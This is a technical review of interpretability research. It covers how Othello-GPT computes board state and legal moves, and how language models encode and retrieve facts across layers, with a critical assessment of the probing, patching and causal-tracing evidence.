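MLPs probably compute most captures. In one position, Nanda split the decoded board into each layer's contribution and found that the MLPs had almost no effect on the colours of most squares, but a strong effect on a stripe of discs in the centre that the opponent had just captured. Nanda guesses that MLPs work out the captures and attention combines them across moves.

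An MLP is suited to this because a flip depends on a combination of discs. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 when three conditions hold and 0 otherwise, a neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$$

is active only when all three hold. He and colleagues found that the MLP of block 2 works like such an AND gate in their example. Its three main inputs are the moves at D3, C4 and B5, with information about who played them, and its output says that C4 has changed colour.

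This calculation is easy because each of the three discs still had the colour of the player who placed it. If an earlier move had flipped the disc on D3, block 2 would have needed its current colour, which the network might not have computed yet. The early blocks therefore have to compute some flips from unreliable information.

### A board built from local rules

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note from the heuristics project, describes a neuron in block 2 that seems to shift the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron doesn't need to check D4 because it is a central square and is never empty.

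The rule depends on a neuron in block 1 that normally inhibits the block 2 neuron. When B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, three heads in block 1 suppress that neuron, so the block 2 neuron can activate.

The rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on the colours of B4 and C4. Suppose black has just played A4, so white moves next and "theirs" means black.

| B4, C4, D4, E4 before the move | B4, C4, D4 after the move | Where the rule is wrong |
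|---|---|---|
| white, white, white, black | black, black, black | nowhere |
| white, black, white, white | black, black, white | D4 |
| black, white, white, black | black, white, white | C4 and D4 |

In the last row, black flanks nothing in this column, so A4 must be legal because of another line. In such cases the network takes longer to reach the right colours, but later blocks usually correct them. Even where the rule applies, it is only part of the explanation. In the note's example, it explains 20–25% of one change in the network's estimate for C4.

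The rule also applies only to these squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The project's members concluded that Othello-GPT probably computes the board by adding up many independent local rules, although they couldn't exclude a more compact algorithm alongside them. Since any one rule can be wrong and other rules can outweigh it, the decoded board should change back and forth as the blocks add their contributions. The team observed this in blocks 1 to 5, where the estimate for a square repeatedly grows stronger and weaker.

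Some of this movement may come from the measurement, because they applied a single probe, trained after block 7, at every depth. Nanda's probe from the same depth was already less accurate after block 4. They acknowledge that separate probes might give somewhat different results. If the pattern is real, the network keeps adding evidence about each square instead of finishing it in a single step, and the board is complete when further evidence no longer changes the answer.

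Maar tested a stricter kind of rule that does take colours into account. Such a rule holds when a certain number of the current player's discs must flip in a given direction before the line reaches one of the opponent's. He found evidence against individual neurons implementing these rules, so the one well-studied neuron may not be typical. The local-rules account could still be right, because the network could spread one rule over several neurons or use cruder rules that are right only on average.

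### From the board to legal moves

Turning the board into moves is easier to describe than building it, because a move's legality depends only on the current board. One example is the block 6 neuron that first led Nanda to the mine/yours coding. Its input weights respond to an empty C1, an opponent's disc on D2 and the current player's disc on E3. When all three conditions hold, C1 is a legal move, and the neuron raises C1's logit.

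But the match isn't perfect. The probe's directions account for 64% of the neuron's input weights. Nearly all the neuron's high activations occur when the pattern is present, but its activation is negative in some positions with the pattern, so it must also depend on something else. The neuron also slightly raises the logit of D2, which makes little sense if it responds to a disc already on that square.

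The heuristics project looked for such neurons systematically. If $k$ squares lie beyond an empty square in some direction, the player can flank between 1 and $k-1$ discs that way, which gives $k-1$ patterns. A corner has seven squares beyond it in each of three directions, so 18 patterns can make it a legal move. In blocks 5 to 7, neurons that each respond to patterns for a single move cover 75.2% of the board's 1,036 patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that respond to patterns for more than one move raises the coverage to 90.6%.

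These figures probably understate the coverage, because the total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for the four central squares, where nobody can play. If the percentages refer to all 1,036, the neurons cover about 81% of the remaining 960 patterns under the stricter threshold and about 98% under the looser one.

Switching off pattern neurons in blocks 4 to 7 lowered the probability of the move they detect by 1.5% on average and hardly changed that of other moves. In block 8, it raised the probability of the detected move by 15% on average. So block 8 still affects the prediction, but its pattern neurons make legal moves less likely. The researchers think this helps make all legal moves equally likely, as the training data requires. For example, a move that is legal along three lines might otherwise get a much higher logit than a move that is legal along one.

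In the smaller network, board features occur mainly in blocks 2 to 5, and He and colleagues found features for legal moves in the MLP of block 6, the last block. The order is the same in the larger network, but the smaller one has no separate final block to even out the logits.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rule-based neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the true state of the board, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether C1 is empty. The paths that lead to a high activation give a readable rule for the neuron.

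In block 6, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Rule-based neurons were most common in blocks 6 and 7. When Singh and colleagues replaced the activations of these neurons with the trees' outputs, in up to seven blocks, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, made accuracy drop sharply, especially in blocks 6 and 7.

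They also tested whether individual rules work as the trees indicate. For each of the 60 squares, they chose two patterns that make it legal to play there, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons for one pattern, the target, and compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other, the control.

| Effect on the move | All squares: target | All squares: control | Outside the central 4 × 4: target | Outside the central 4 × 4: control |
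|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is specific to the target pattern, since the move loses about twice as much probability when it depends on that pattern as when it doesn't. On the strictest measure, the target effect is about four times the control effect across all squares and about ten times outside the centre. Near the centre, the neurons for different patterns seem to overlap more.

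### How clean is the division?

These results support a rough division of labour in which early blocks gather moves and work out flips, while many neurons in blocks 6 and 7 convert board patterns into moves. But part of the contrast comes from the method. The trees can only use the current board and the latest move, so they can describe a neuron that reads a finished board much better than one that combines fragments of the game's history. A tree would fit an early neuron badly even if that neuron followed a simple rule about the order of two old moves.

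Zhang (2026) ran into a similar limit when extracting rules from sparse features instead of neurons in a transformer trained on a game. A single tree fully explained more than 70% of the features. For most of the rest, the problem was that the tree lacked suitable descriptions to work with, not that it was too simple.

The replacement test has the same weakness. The trees receive the true board from outside the network, so a tree that replaces an early neuron may supply information that the network hasn't yet computed. The test is more informative for late neurons, where it shows that the board and the latest move are enough to reproduce most of what they contribute. The removal test also compares blocks unfairly, because it removes all the rule-based neurons in a block, and blocks 6 and 7 have the most. Removing the same number from each block would be a better test.

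Other evidence suggests that the two stages overlap. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream after block 6 and could already separate legal from illegal moves and tell which rule an illegal move breaks. Accuracy for the board levels off at the same block. If the network computed moves only after finishing the board, legality should not be readable until block 7. Pattern neurons are also active in block 5, before accuracy for the board has stopped improving. Nanda noticed the overlap too and suggested that the changeover might happen at a different depth for each square.

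*MetaOthello* describes a further step between the board and the moves, in a network that learned both normal Othello and a variant in which only the outermost discs of a line flip. The MLP in block 4 writes a signal mainly on the squares where the two games would give different boards. One head in block 5 passes this signal on, and that block's MLP uses it to favour one game's moves. Removing this circuit lowered the total probability of legal moves slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A standard Othello-GPT never has to choose between games, so it may not have this step. Still, the example shows that the middle blocks can do specialised work other than building the board or detecting legal moves.

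The incomplete effects of switching off neurons are harder to explain. In two thirds of the positions outside the centre, the move kept more than 10% of its original probability. Across all squares, its logit fell by 1.6, which makes it about five times less likely relative to other moves. In an example from Singh and colleagues' appendix, a legal move's logit starts about 6.4 above those of illegal moves, so a drop of this size would close only a quarter of the gap. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

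Some of these may be neurons that the trees describe badly. A tree with four questions can't fully capture a pattern with five conditions, such as a line that flanks three discs. Attention heads could also contribute. The test itself may account for part of the shortfall, because Singh and colleagues excluded positions that contained the control pattern but don't mention excluding those where a third pattern made the same move legal. In those positions, the move should stay likely even if the trees are perfectly accurate.

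Block 8 may also hide some of the effect. Its pattern neurons normally lower the logits of legal moves, and Nanda found signs that its MLP does this less when something earlier in the network changes. If switching off the neurons that promote a move also weakens this suppression, the move's logit falls by less than those neurons normally contribute. A cleaner test would use only positions where a single pattern makes the move legal, and would keep block 8's output fixed at its normal-run value. If the move still kept much of its probability, other heads or neurons must be detecting the same pattern, or the network must be able to predict the move without using that pattern.

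## Does the model ever find the legal moves before it has the board?

Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, Othello-GPT often has the right legal moves while its internal board is still wrong. It therefore can't be working out legal moves only from a finished board.

### The test

For each position in a game, they looked for two points in the network:

1. The earliest block after which the linear probe for mine, yours and empty gets all 64 squares right.
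2. The earliest block after which the logit lens gives the right moves. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate residual stream, which shows what the network would predict if it stopped there. If the position has $N$ legal moves, the $N$ highest logits must all belong to legal moves.

In the first few moves of a game, the board and the legal moves sometimes both become correct at the same block. Nanda and colleagues suspect the model has memorised these positions, because Othello has few openings. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes become correct at an earlier block than the board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. The share of positions where the probe doesn't get the whole board right at any block also grows.

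The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. Each block has its own probe, but the unembedding is trained only on the final stream, so the lens can miss moves that the network has already computed in another form. The board, however, counts as wrong if even one disc is wrong, including a disc that affects no legal move. The experimenter also gives the lens $N$, so the network only has to rank the squares. With two empty squares and one legal move, a random ranking is right half the time, and a correct guess counts as a success even if the next block reverses the ranking.

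### Requiring less of the board

Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with two looser standards for the board. The first requires only 90% of the squares (58 of 64) to be correct. The legal moves still came before the board in some end games, which is surprising because the probe already averages 90.9% at block 1. In these positions, either the moves are right very early or the board is much harder to read than usual.

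The second standard requires only the squares that make the legal moves playable to be correct. For a move that flanks one disc, these are the empty square, the flanked disc and the disc at the far end of the line. Even by this standard, the model sometimes found the legal moves before it had the squares right. This is the strongest version of the result, since a network that derived a move from these squares would need to have them right first. The probe could still be at fault if the neurons that detect legal moves read the discs along slightly different directions than the probe does.

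### Why a shortcut can work late in the game

Suppose black is to move late in the game, C3 is empty, and the rest of row C is full. If C4 is white, this line makes C3 legal for black unless C5, C6, C7 and C8 are all white too. If each of those four were equally likely to be black or white, the line would make the move legal 15 times out of 16. If D3 and D4 are also white and the lines behind them are full, all three lines would fail only once in 4,096 times. The real odds are less favourable, because Othello moves flip whole lines and neighbouring discs often match. But C3's neighbours still nearly determine whether the move is legal, and if they are all black, it is certainly illegal.

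The same shortcut fails in the opening. In the starting position, ten empty squares touch a white disc, but black can play on only four of them. From the other six, the line through the white disc reaches an empty square before a black disc. Many lines are interrupted this way early in the game, but most of the empty squares that interrupt them are filled later.

By the last move, the network doesn't even need information about neighbouring squares, because only one square is empty and any legal move must be there. It can find that square from the list of earlier moves, which the attention heads in block 1 already collect.

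Nanda and colleagues suggest that a late-game circuit might combine "empty" with simple features such as "surrounded by my discs" or "on the border", but they don't locate one. The heuristics project found neurons that respond to the move number almost regardless of which moves the players made. Such neurons could give a shortcut more weight late in the game, when it is more reliable.

### Why the board becomes harder to read

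The probe's accuracy also drops towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest two explanations. The network may not need to complete the board, because another circuit already supplies the moves, or it may fail to compute the board in time and have learned the other circuit to compensate.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives some support to the first reading. The researchers took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. With Mamba, an architecture that doesn't use attention, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. They conclude that such a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to get the legal moves. However, many wrong discs don't affect the legal moves, so we would need to know how often the same number of random errors would also leave those moves unchanged.

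The researchers also trained several architectures, including a transformer, on small new tasks with random labels. Afterwards, the networks gave more similar answers for two different boards if the boards had the same legal moves. This result suggests that next-move training favours the distinctions that matter for the next move, but it doesn't show what Othello-GPT computes at move 50.

Part of the drop may need neither explanation, because the test gets harder as the board fills. Empty squares are easy to identify, and there are fewer of them later on. Suppose the probe misreads 1% of discs throughout the game and never misreads an empty square. If errors are independent, it gets the whole board right 87% of the time after move 10, when there are 14 discs, but only 58% of the time after move 50, when there are 54, even though the network is no worse at working out colours.

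Passes could add to the problem. Nanda and colleagues describe their labels in terms of odd and even moves. If they applied this rule after a pass, "mine" and "yours" would be swapped for every disc, and a correct board would count as almost entirely wrong. Baldwin notes that passes are most common late in the game. Such positions would usually count as ones where the board never becomes correct, so they can't explain the cases where it becomes correct after the model has found the legal moves. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by replaying each game to find out whose turn it is.

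Their results also provide little evidence that the network is worse at late moves. According to their appendix, the 7.1% they report for illegal moves at move 58 is the chance of at least one illegal move up to that point. That is about 0.13% per move, and the cumulative chance would rise even if every move were equally difficult.

### Edits in the end game

When Nanda and colleagues edited the model's board after move 30, the edits removed 94% of the errors (from 1.988 to 0.112), almost as many as the 96% in their main experiment on changing a disc's owner. If a shortcut had replaced the board by that stage of the game, the edits should have stopped working.

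This also limits how often the network could be choosing moves without using the board. Suppose edits work perfectly in some positions and do nothing in the rest, and that positions in both groups have about two errors when unedited. Then edits do nothing in at most 6% of the positions. If the legal moves come before the board in more than 6% of this sample, the network must still use disc colours in some of those positions.

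But the edit doesn't show which blocks use them. Nanda and colleagues add the new direction at every block, so the edit also reaches any shortcut in the early blocks. If the shortcut for C3 depends on the colour of C4, flipping C4 changes its output too. These edits succeed, so the predictions can't come mainly from a late-game circuit that uses only which squares are empty, but they could come from one that uses the colours of a few nearby squares.

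The difference in editing methods could explain why Hazineh and colleagues saw only weak effects late in the game, which they attributed to surface statistics. They edited one block at a time, and an edit in the middle of the network comes too late to change moves that a shortcut has already written to the stream. Edits at every block would change both the shortcut and the later computation. Both results could then be right, but a shortcut that reads the colours of neighbouring discs still uses part of the board, so it relies on more than correlations between moves.

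The weak late-game effects may also come from their measure, which compares the logits for two boards that differ in the last move. Suppose every empty square is legal on both boards late in the game. The two lists of legal moves then differ only in the two squares played last, since each is still empty on the other board. The logits are already very similar before the edit, so even a perfect edit can improve the similarity only slightly. The effects would therefore be weak late in the game even in a network that used the board throughout.

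I would separate these explanations by counting errors after single-block edits, with separate results for each stage of the game. 

Baldwin's 28,000 whole-board edits come closest, but Baldwin breaks the results down by block and not by move number.

### Several circuits or gradual refinement

Nanda and colleagues propose two accounts of how moves can come before the board. In the first, several circuits run in parallel. One derives moves from the board, another uses a shortcut, and their contributions are added together in the logits. In the second, early blocks produce a rough board and a rough prediction, and later blocks gradually refine both. The accounts can also be combined, with a simple circuit making an initial prediction that is later corrected using the board.

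If refinement were the whole story, the board and the prediction should improve at a similar pace. Nanda and colleagues report both by block, averaged over whole games:

| After block | Top move illegal under the logit lens | Squares the probe misreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 11.2% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
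| 8 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The model clearly has a rough estimate of the legal moves early on. After block 1, its top move is already legal in 78.5% of cases, although only about a quarter of the empty squares are legal in a typical position. From block 2 to block 5, each block removes about 40% of the remaining board errors and between 26% and 38% of the remaining illegal top moves. From block 6 onward, each block removes about 70% of the remaining illegal top moves, while the board improves little. This fits an early estimate followed by a separate stage that reads the board. Neurons that detect legal moves are also most common in blocks 6 and 7.

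Brodjian and colleagues studied a network of the same size that predicts the next view of two moving discs. The logit lens shows a rough version of the next view after block 3 and most of it after block 5. When they overwrote the stream after any block from 3 to 8 with a vector computed from a different state of the scene, the prediction changed as intended. In Othello, the same method worked only after blocks 4 and 5, which suggests that the prediction depends on the board over a narrower range of blocks.

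They also stopped the Othello network from attending to earlier positions in its last blocks. Doing this from block 7 onward raised the prediction loss by only 0.013, from a normal value of 2.029, while doing it from block 5 raised it by more than 0.258. The last two blocks therefore need almost nothing more from the move history, although they could still refine a draft at the current position. However, all the Othello edits were at move 20, earlier in the game than the point where the network starts to find the legal moves before the board, so it could work differently in end games.

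The C3 example suggests a more direct test. It would start from a position where C4 is white and C3 is legal only through row C, then edit the residual stream after block 1 so that C5 to C8 are all white. This makes C3 illegal without changing its neighbours. If the early move predictions come from a rough version of the board, C3's logit-lens score should fall within the next few blocks. If they come from a shortcut based on neighbours, the score should stay high until later blocks use the rest of the row. The edit would have to be repeated at each block so that attention to earlier moves doesn't restore the old colours.

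## Do language models complete facts about the world in their middle layers?

Researchers can probe all 64 squares of an Othello board, but they can't probe everything a language model represents, so they pick one property at a time. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) picked places and dates. They ran about 187,000 names and headlines through Llama-2 and Pythia models. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude or the year from the residual stream at the last token of each name or headline. The probes improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, much as the Othello probes do.

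The table gives their results for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models at 60% of the depth. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the probe explains on names it did not train on. The error columns, which are for the 70B model, give the share of names that the probe places closer to the tested name's true location or date than it places the tested name itself, so guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, the probe's training data left out every name from the same country, state, borough, century, decade or year as the tested name.

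| Dataset | Names | $R^2$, 7B | $R^2$, 70B | Error | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
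| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones, so the information is about as linear as the Othello board is when its squares are coded as mine or yours. Prompting the model for a place's location also made little difference. The model seems to retrieve the location whenever the place's name appears, even when the text doesn't require it.

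If a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could still score well by learning the centre of each country. The last column tests this by leaving out a whole country. The error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents more than a place's country, and note that a finer hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

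### What the probes could be picking up

Texts about neighbouring cities mention the same rivers, languages and politicians. Any vector that summarises which words occur near a name therefore contains some geographic information. Researchers had recovered the rough relative coordinates of cities from word co-occurrence and word embeddings long before Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

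That difference in scale makes the comparison hard to judge. A fair test would be to train the same probe on co-occurrence vectors for the same 39,585 places, which would give a baseline like the one that isolates flips in Othello. The improvement with depth suggests that the layers add something to the token embeddings, but many names consist of several tokens, and part of the improvement may come from combining them.

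Their causal checks act on single neurons. In the 7B model, they found a neuron in layer 19 of 32 whose activity follows the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing this neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book, in prompts that named the work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19". Switching off a neuron related to location made the model worse at some geographical completions. After "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh.

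These neurons affect predictions. But the experimenters fixed the date neuron at every token, including the last one, where it could have directly raised the probability of a decade's digit. The test therefore doesn't show that later layers read the date from the position of the title. A test closer to the Othello edits would shift the model's activations along the probe's longitude direction, only at the city's name, and check which time zone the model then predicts for the city.

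### From a name to a fact

GPT-2 XL continues the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to measure how much each internal state contributes to such an answer. The method adds noise to the subject so that the model fails, then restores a saved state and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. States in the last layers at the last token of the prompt were also important, and attention mattered more there.

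A further test by Meng and colleagues roughly indicates when retrieval is complete. They restored a state at the end of the subject but froze the MLPs there at their noisy outputs. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, because retrieval from those states depends on the later MLPs, but restoring one in higher layers helped almost as much as before. They propose that middle-layer MLPs recognise the subject and add information about it stored during training, and that attention in high layers copies the result to the last token.

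The exact layer is less certain than the order. Hase and colleagues point out that tracing in practice restores several adjacent layers at once, often five or ten, which makes the location less precise. Layer 15 of 48 is also only about a third of the way through the model.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from there. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%, and did so at earlier layers. For "Beats Music is owned by", this gives three steps:

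1. At "Music", early MLPs add many properties of the company.
2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract "Apple" from the position of "Music".

Attention heads extracted the attribute this way in about 70% of the predictions examined. Many of these heads store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the MLPs don't hold all of those links.

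The model builds up a broad description at the name, and the answer is only one part of it. When Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream at the end of "Iron Man", at layer 40 of 48, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of the top 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject kept rising with depth, to nearly 50%, even in layers where the last position was already extracting the answer. Later layers may only be turning properties into a form that the unembedding can decode. Still, this measure provides no evidence that the description stops changing before the model starts to use it.

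### Does the account hold for newer models?

The first step looks somewhat different in Qwen models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fit the original account, with the strongest effects in early MLPs. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, restoring attention in the earliest layers had the larger effect, especially around the fourth layer.

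Choe and colleagues' follow-up tests gave conflicting results. Freezing the attention outputs in their noisy state hardly reduced the effect in the Qwen models, but setting them to zero in five neighbouring layers reduced the number of relevant words the model produced for a subject. They conclude that the freezing test was too weak and that early attention contributes more to recall than the MLPs do.

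I think there is a simpler explanation. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also reports that early attention at the subject's last token has a strong effect in GPT-J, and attributes this to the model assembling a name that spans several tokens. Without attention, the last token of "Beats Music" is just "Music", and no MLP could look up the right company. Setting early attention to zero would therefore damage recall even if the MLPs held all the facts. Testing subjects with single-token names would separate the two explanations, because those names don't need to be assembled.

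*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also favours an explanation that includes the MLPs. It traces facts in two ordinary language models and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words and can attend in both directions. All four have the early MLP site at the subject and the late attention site at the answer. Early attention also contributes in Qwen and in Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights, but its role is secondary.

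The task does not require this division of labour. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can select the right attribute of a subject in more than one way. In one construction, attention mixes all positions equally and an MLP picks out the attribute. Another construction has no MLP, and each relation has an attention head that copies the matching part of the subject's vector. Different model families could therefore learn different solutions.

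### Properties with a different depth profile

A city's location is fixed, but an object's position in a puzzle has to come from the prompt. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on three kinds of spatial puzzle. The models had to combine relations such as "A is left of B", track a heading through several turns, or follow a list of movements to a final coordinate.

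In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the probes worked best in the middle layers and much worse towards the output. In English, $R^2$ for relations peaked at 0.37, at layer 19 of 28. For the final coordinate, the peak was 0.40 at layer 20 according to the results table, but about 0.25 around layer 16 according to the text. The probes could hardly read the heading at any layer. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, the board stays readable to the end.

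The later layers may still hold the position despite the fall. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single token, so the last layers needed only the chosen option, and other content added there could make the coordinates harder for a probe to find. The probes also trained on only 2,000 puzzles per task and language, fewer than the 3,500-plus dimensions in each activation, so their accuracy depends on how well they cope with so few examples.

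Other results in the same work don't fit a mid-depth peak very well. In instruction-tuned Llama, the probes did best between layers 22 and 26 of 32. For the base version of Qwen, the table lists layer 31 as best for both readable tasks, but Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so that row must contain an error. If the row belongs to a 32-layer model, that model's best layer was the last or next to last.

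An and colleagues also report that replacing activations changes the answers most at layers 14 to 18 and very little in the final layers. But the graph they cite shows how much the activations changed, which is weaker evidence than a change in answers. Probes worked about as well on the Llama model as on Qwen, yet Llama answered only 0–4% of the puzzles correctly, well below chance. Either it didn't give its answers in the required form or it didn't use the positions.

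Some features appear much earlier than the middle. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, replaced each MLP in the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B with a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP with a few active features at a time. At the position of the year in prompts such as "In 2020", they found a feature for names of public figures at layer 4 and one for the coronavirus pandemic at layer 7. They had expected early layers to represent years only as numbers, with events appearing in later layers.

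This seems compatible with the account of recall above. If "2020" acts as the subject, early MLPs should start adding what the model learned to associate with that year. The interpretation of the features is less certain, because their descriptions come from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue whose entries can change. The evidence that the general date features matter is stronger. When Govindan and colleagues reversed 31 of them, mostly in layers 4 to 7, the model went from slightly preferring answers tied to 2020 to slightly preferring answers with a relative time. Reversing 31 random features barely changed the preference.

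Years also provide a late case. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are. The larger models' ratings fit a scale on which years become less distinct the further they are from about 2025. For two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of 2025, the distance is

$$d = \bigl|\log|2025-i| - \log|2025-j|\bigr|$$

On this scale, 2000 and 2020 are 1.61 apart, while 1800 and 1850 are only 0.25 apart. In the Qwen models, probes found the ordinary numerical distance in early layers, and the distance relative to 2025 peaked in later ones. But the probes read the last position, where the model was about to give a rating that follows this same scale, so the late peak may come from the answer itself.

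*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe detects whether a column of digits produces a carry about equally well at every layer, with no clear peak. Moving the residual stream along the probe's directions did not change the carries correctly. One possible reason is that a column usually carries when its two digits add up to more than 9, which a linear probe can compute from the digits alone. The probe would then succeed at every layer that represents the digits, whether or not the model has computed a carry.

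### Why the edited position matters

The tic-tac-toe experiment in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* seems to contradict the claim that language models complete facts about the world in their middle layers. It used a Qwen2.5-1.5B that had learned by reinforcement learning to choose the best move on a board described in the prompt. The experiment paired boards that differed only in the square of one opposing piece, then copied one board's activations to the answer position of the other. This switched most moves at layer 25 of 28 but none at layers 13, 17 or 21.

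However, the description of the board is at earlier positions, which still held the original board. If attention carries the needed information to the answer position between layers 21 and 25, copying the stream before then is too early. The two streams may hardly differ at that point, and information that attention later brings from the original board can outweigh any difference. By layer 25, the copied stream contains the result.

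For a fact or board that a model builds at one position and uses at another, the expected results are:

| Edited position | Before attention carries the information over | After attention carries it over |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model builds it (the name or the board description) | the answer changes | little or no effect |
| Where the model answers | little or no effect | the answer changes |

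Meng and colleagues found this pattern for facts, with an early site at the subject and a late one at the last token. Anyone who tested only the last token would have concluded that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts near its output. Othello-GPT instead assembles the current board and predicts the next move at the same position, that of the latest move, which is why an edit there can work in the middle blocks.

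So the tic-tac-toe result shows at which layer the decision reaches the answer position, but not where the model finishes processing the board. Copying the activations at the board positions at layers 13, 17 and 21 would test this. If the model has processed the board by then but has not yet moved the result to the answer position, the copied activations should change the move.

The same work reports a second null result. A probe on the middle layers identifies with perfect accuracy whether X or O is to move, but pushing the stream along the difference between the two never made the model switch from one player's moves to the other's. The researchers conclude that this direction alone doesn't determine the move. But if they changed the stream only at the tokens the model was generating, the prompt still contained the real turn, and attention could retrieve it from there.

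*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) supports the importance of position. It compares language models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a model into an assistant. In one task, the models judged whether statements were true, including statements with a negation. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several models did not use it in their answers until after post-training.

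Laubrock then exchanged activations between the two versions of a model at selected positions. By mid-depth, the repair was in the positions after the statement, which hold the question and the cue for an answer. Before mid-depth, the statement's own positions contributed too, strongly in one of the four models traced. The experiment traces a difference between two versions of a model, so it doesn't locate the truth of the statement itself. But it is direct evidence that experiments at the statement and at the question can give opposite results at the same layer.

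### Keeping track of what is in a box

A story in which things change is closer to an Othello game, where the board changes with every move, than fixed facts about a city are. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe several changes, and end with a query such as "Box 1 contains the". Most of its results are for CodeLlama-13B.

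The researchers trained probes on the final token to test whether the model had computed the state of all the boxes. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes identified the right box less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The final token therefore encodes the contents of the queried box but little about the others. The researchers also did not find updated contents at the phrases that describe the changes, so the model does not seem to keep a running record there.

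The model also doesn't apply the changes one after another across its layers. If it did, probes should find what a box held before the last change at an earlier layer than its final contents. Instead, they found both around the same layers, with lower accuracy for the older states. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the information it needs in parallel once the query identifies the relevant box.

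They traced the retrieval through four groups of attention heads:

1. In early layers, heads at a box's label in the story collect information about the object's place in the text.
2. In middle layers, heads at the label in the query look back to the earlier mention of that box and fetch this information.
3. Also in middle layers, heads at the final token copy it from the query's label.
4. In later layers, heads at the final token attend to the object itself and raise its logit.

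In the middle layers, the final token receives a pointer to an object's position in the text, roughly "the second object listed". The object's name arrives later. Copying the final token's stream from a text with different objects confirmed this, because the model then named objects from its own text, at the positions given by the pointer from the other text. A middle-layer copy can therefore move the pointer without the content, which is another way a patch like the one in the tic-tac-toe study could miss information.

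*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a similar route for stories about what characters believe.

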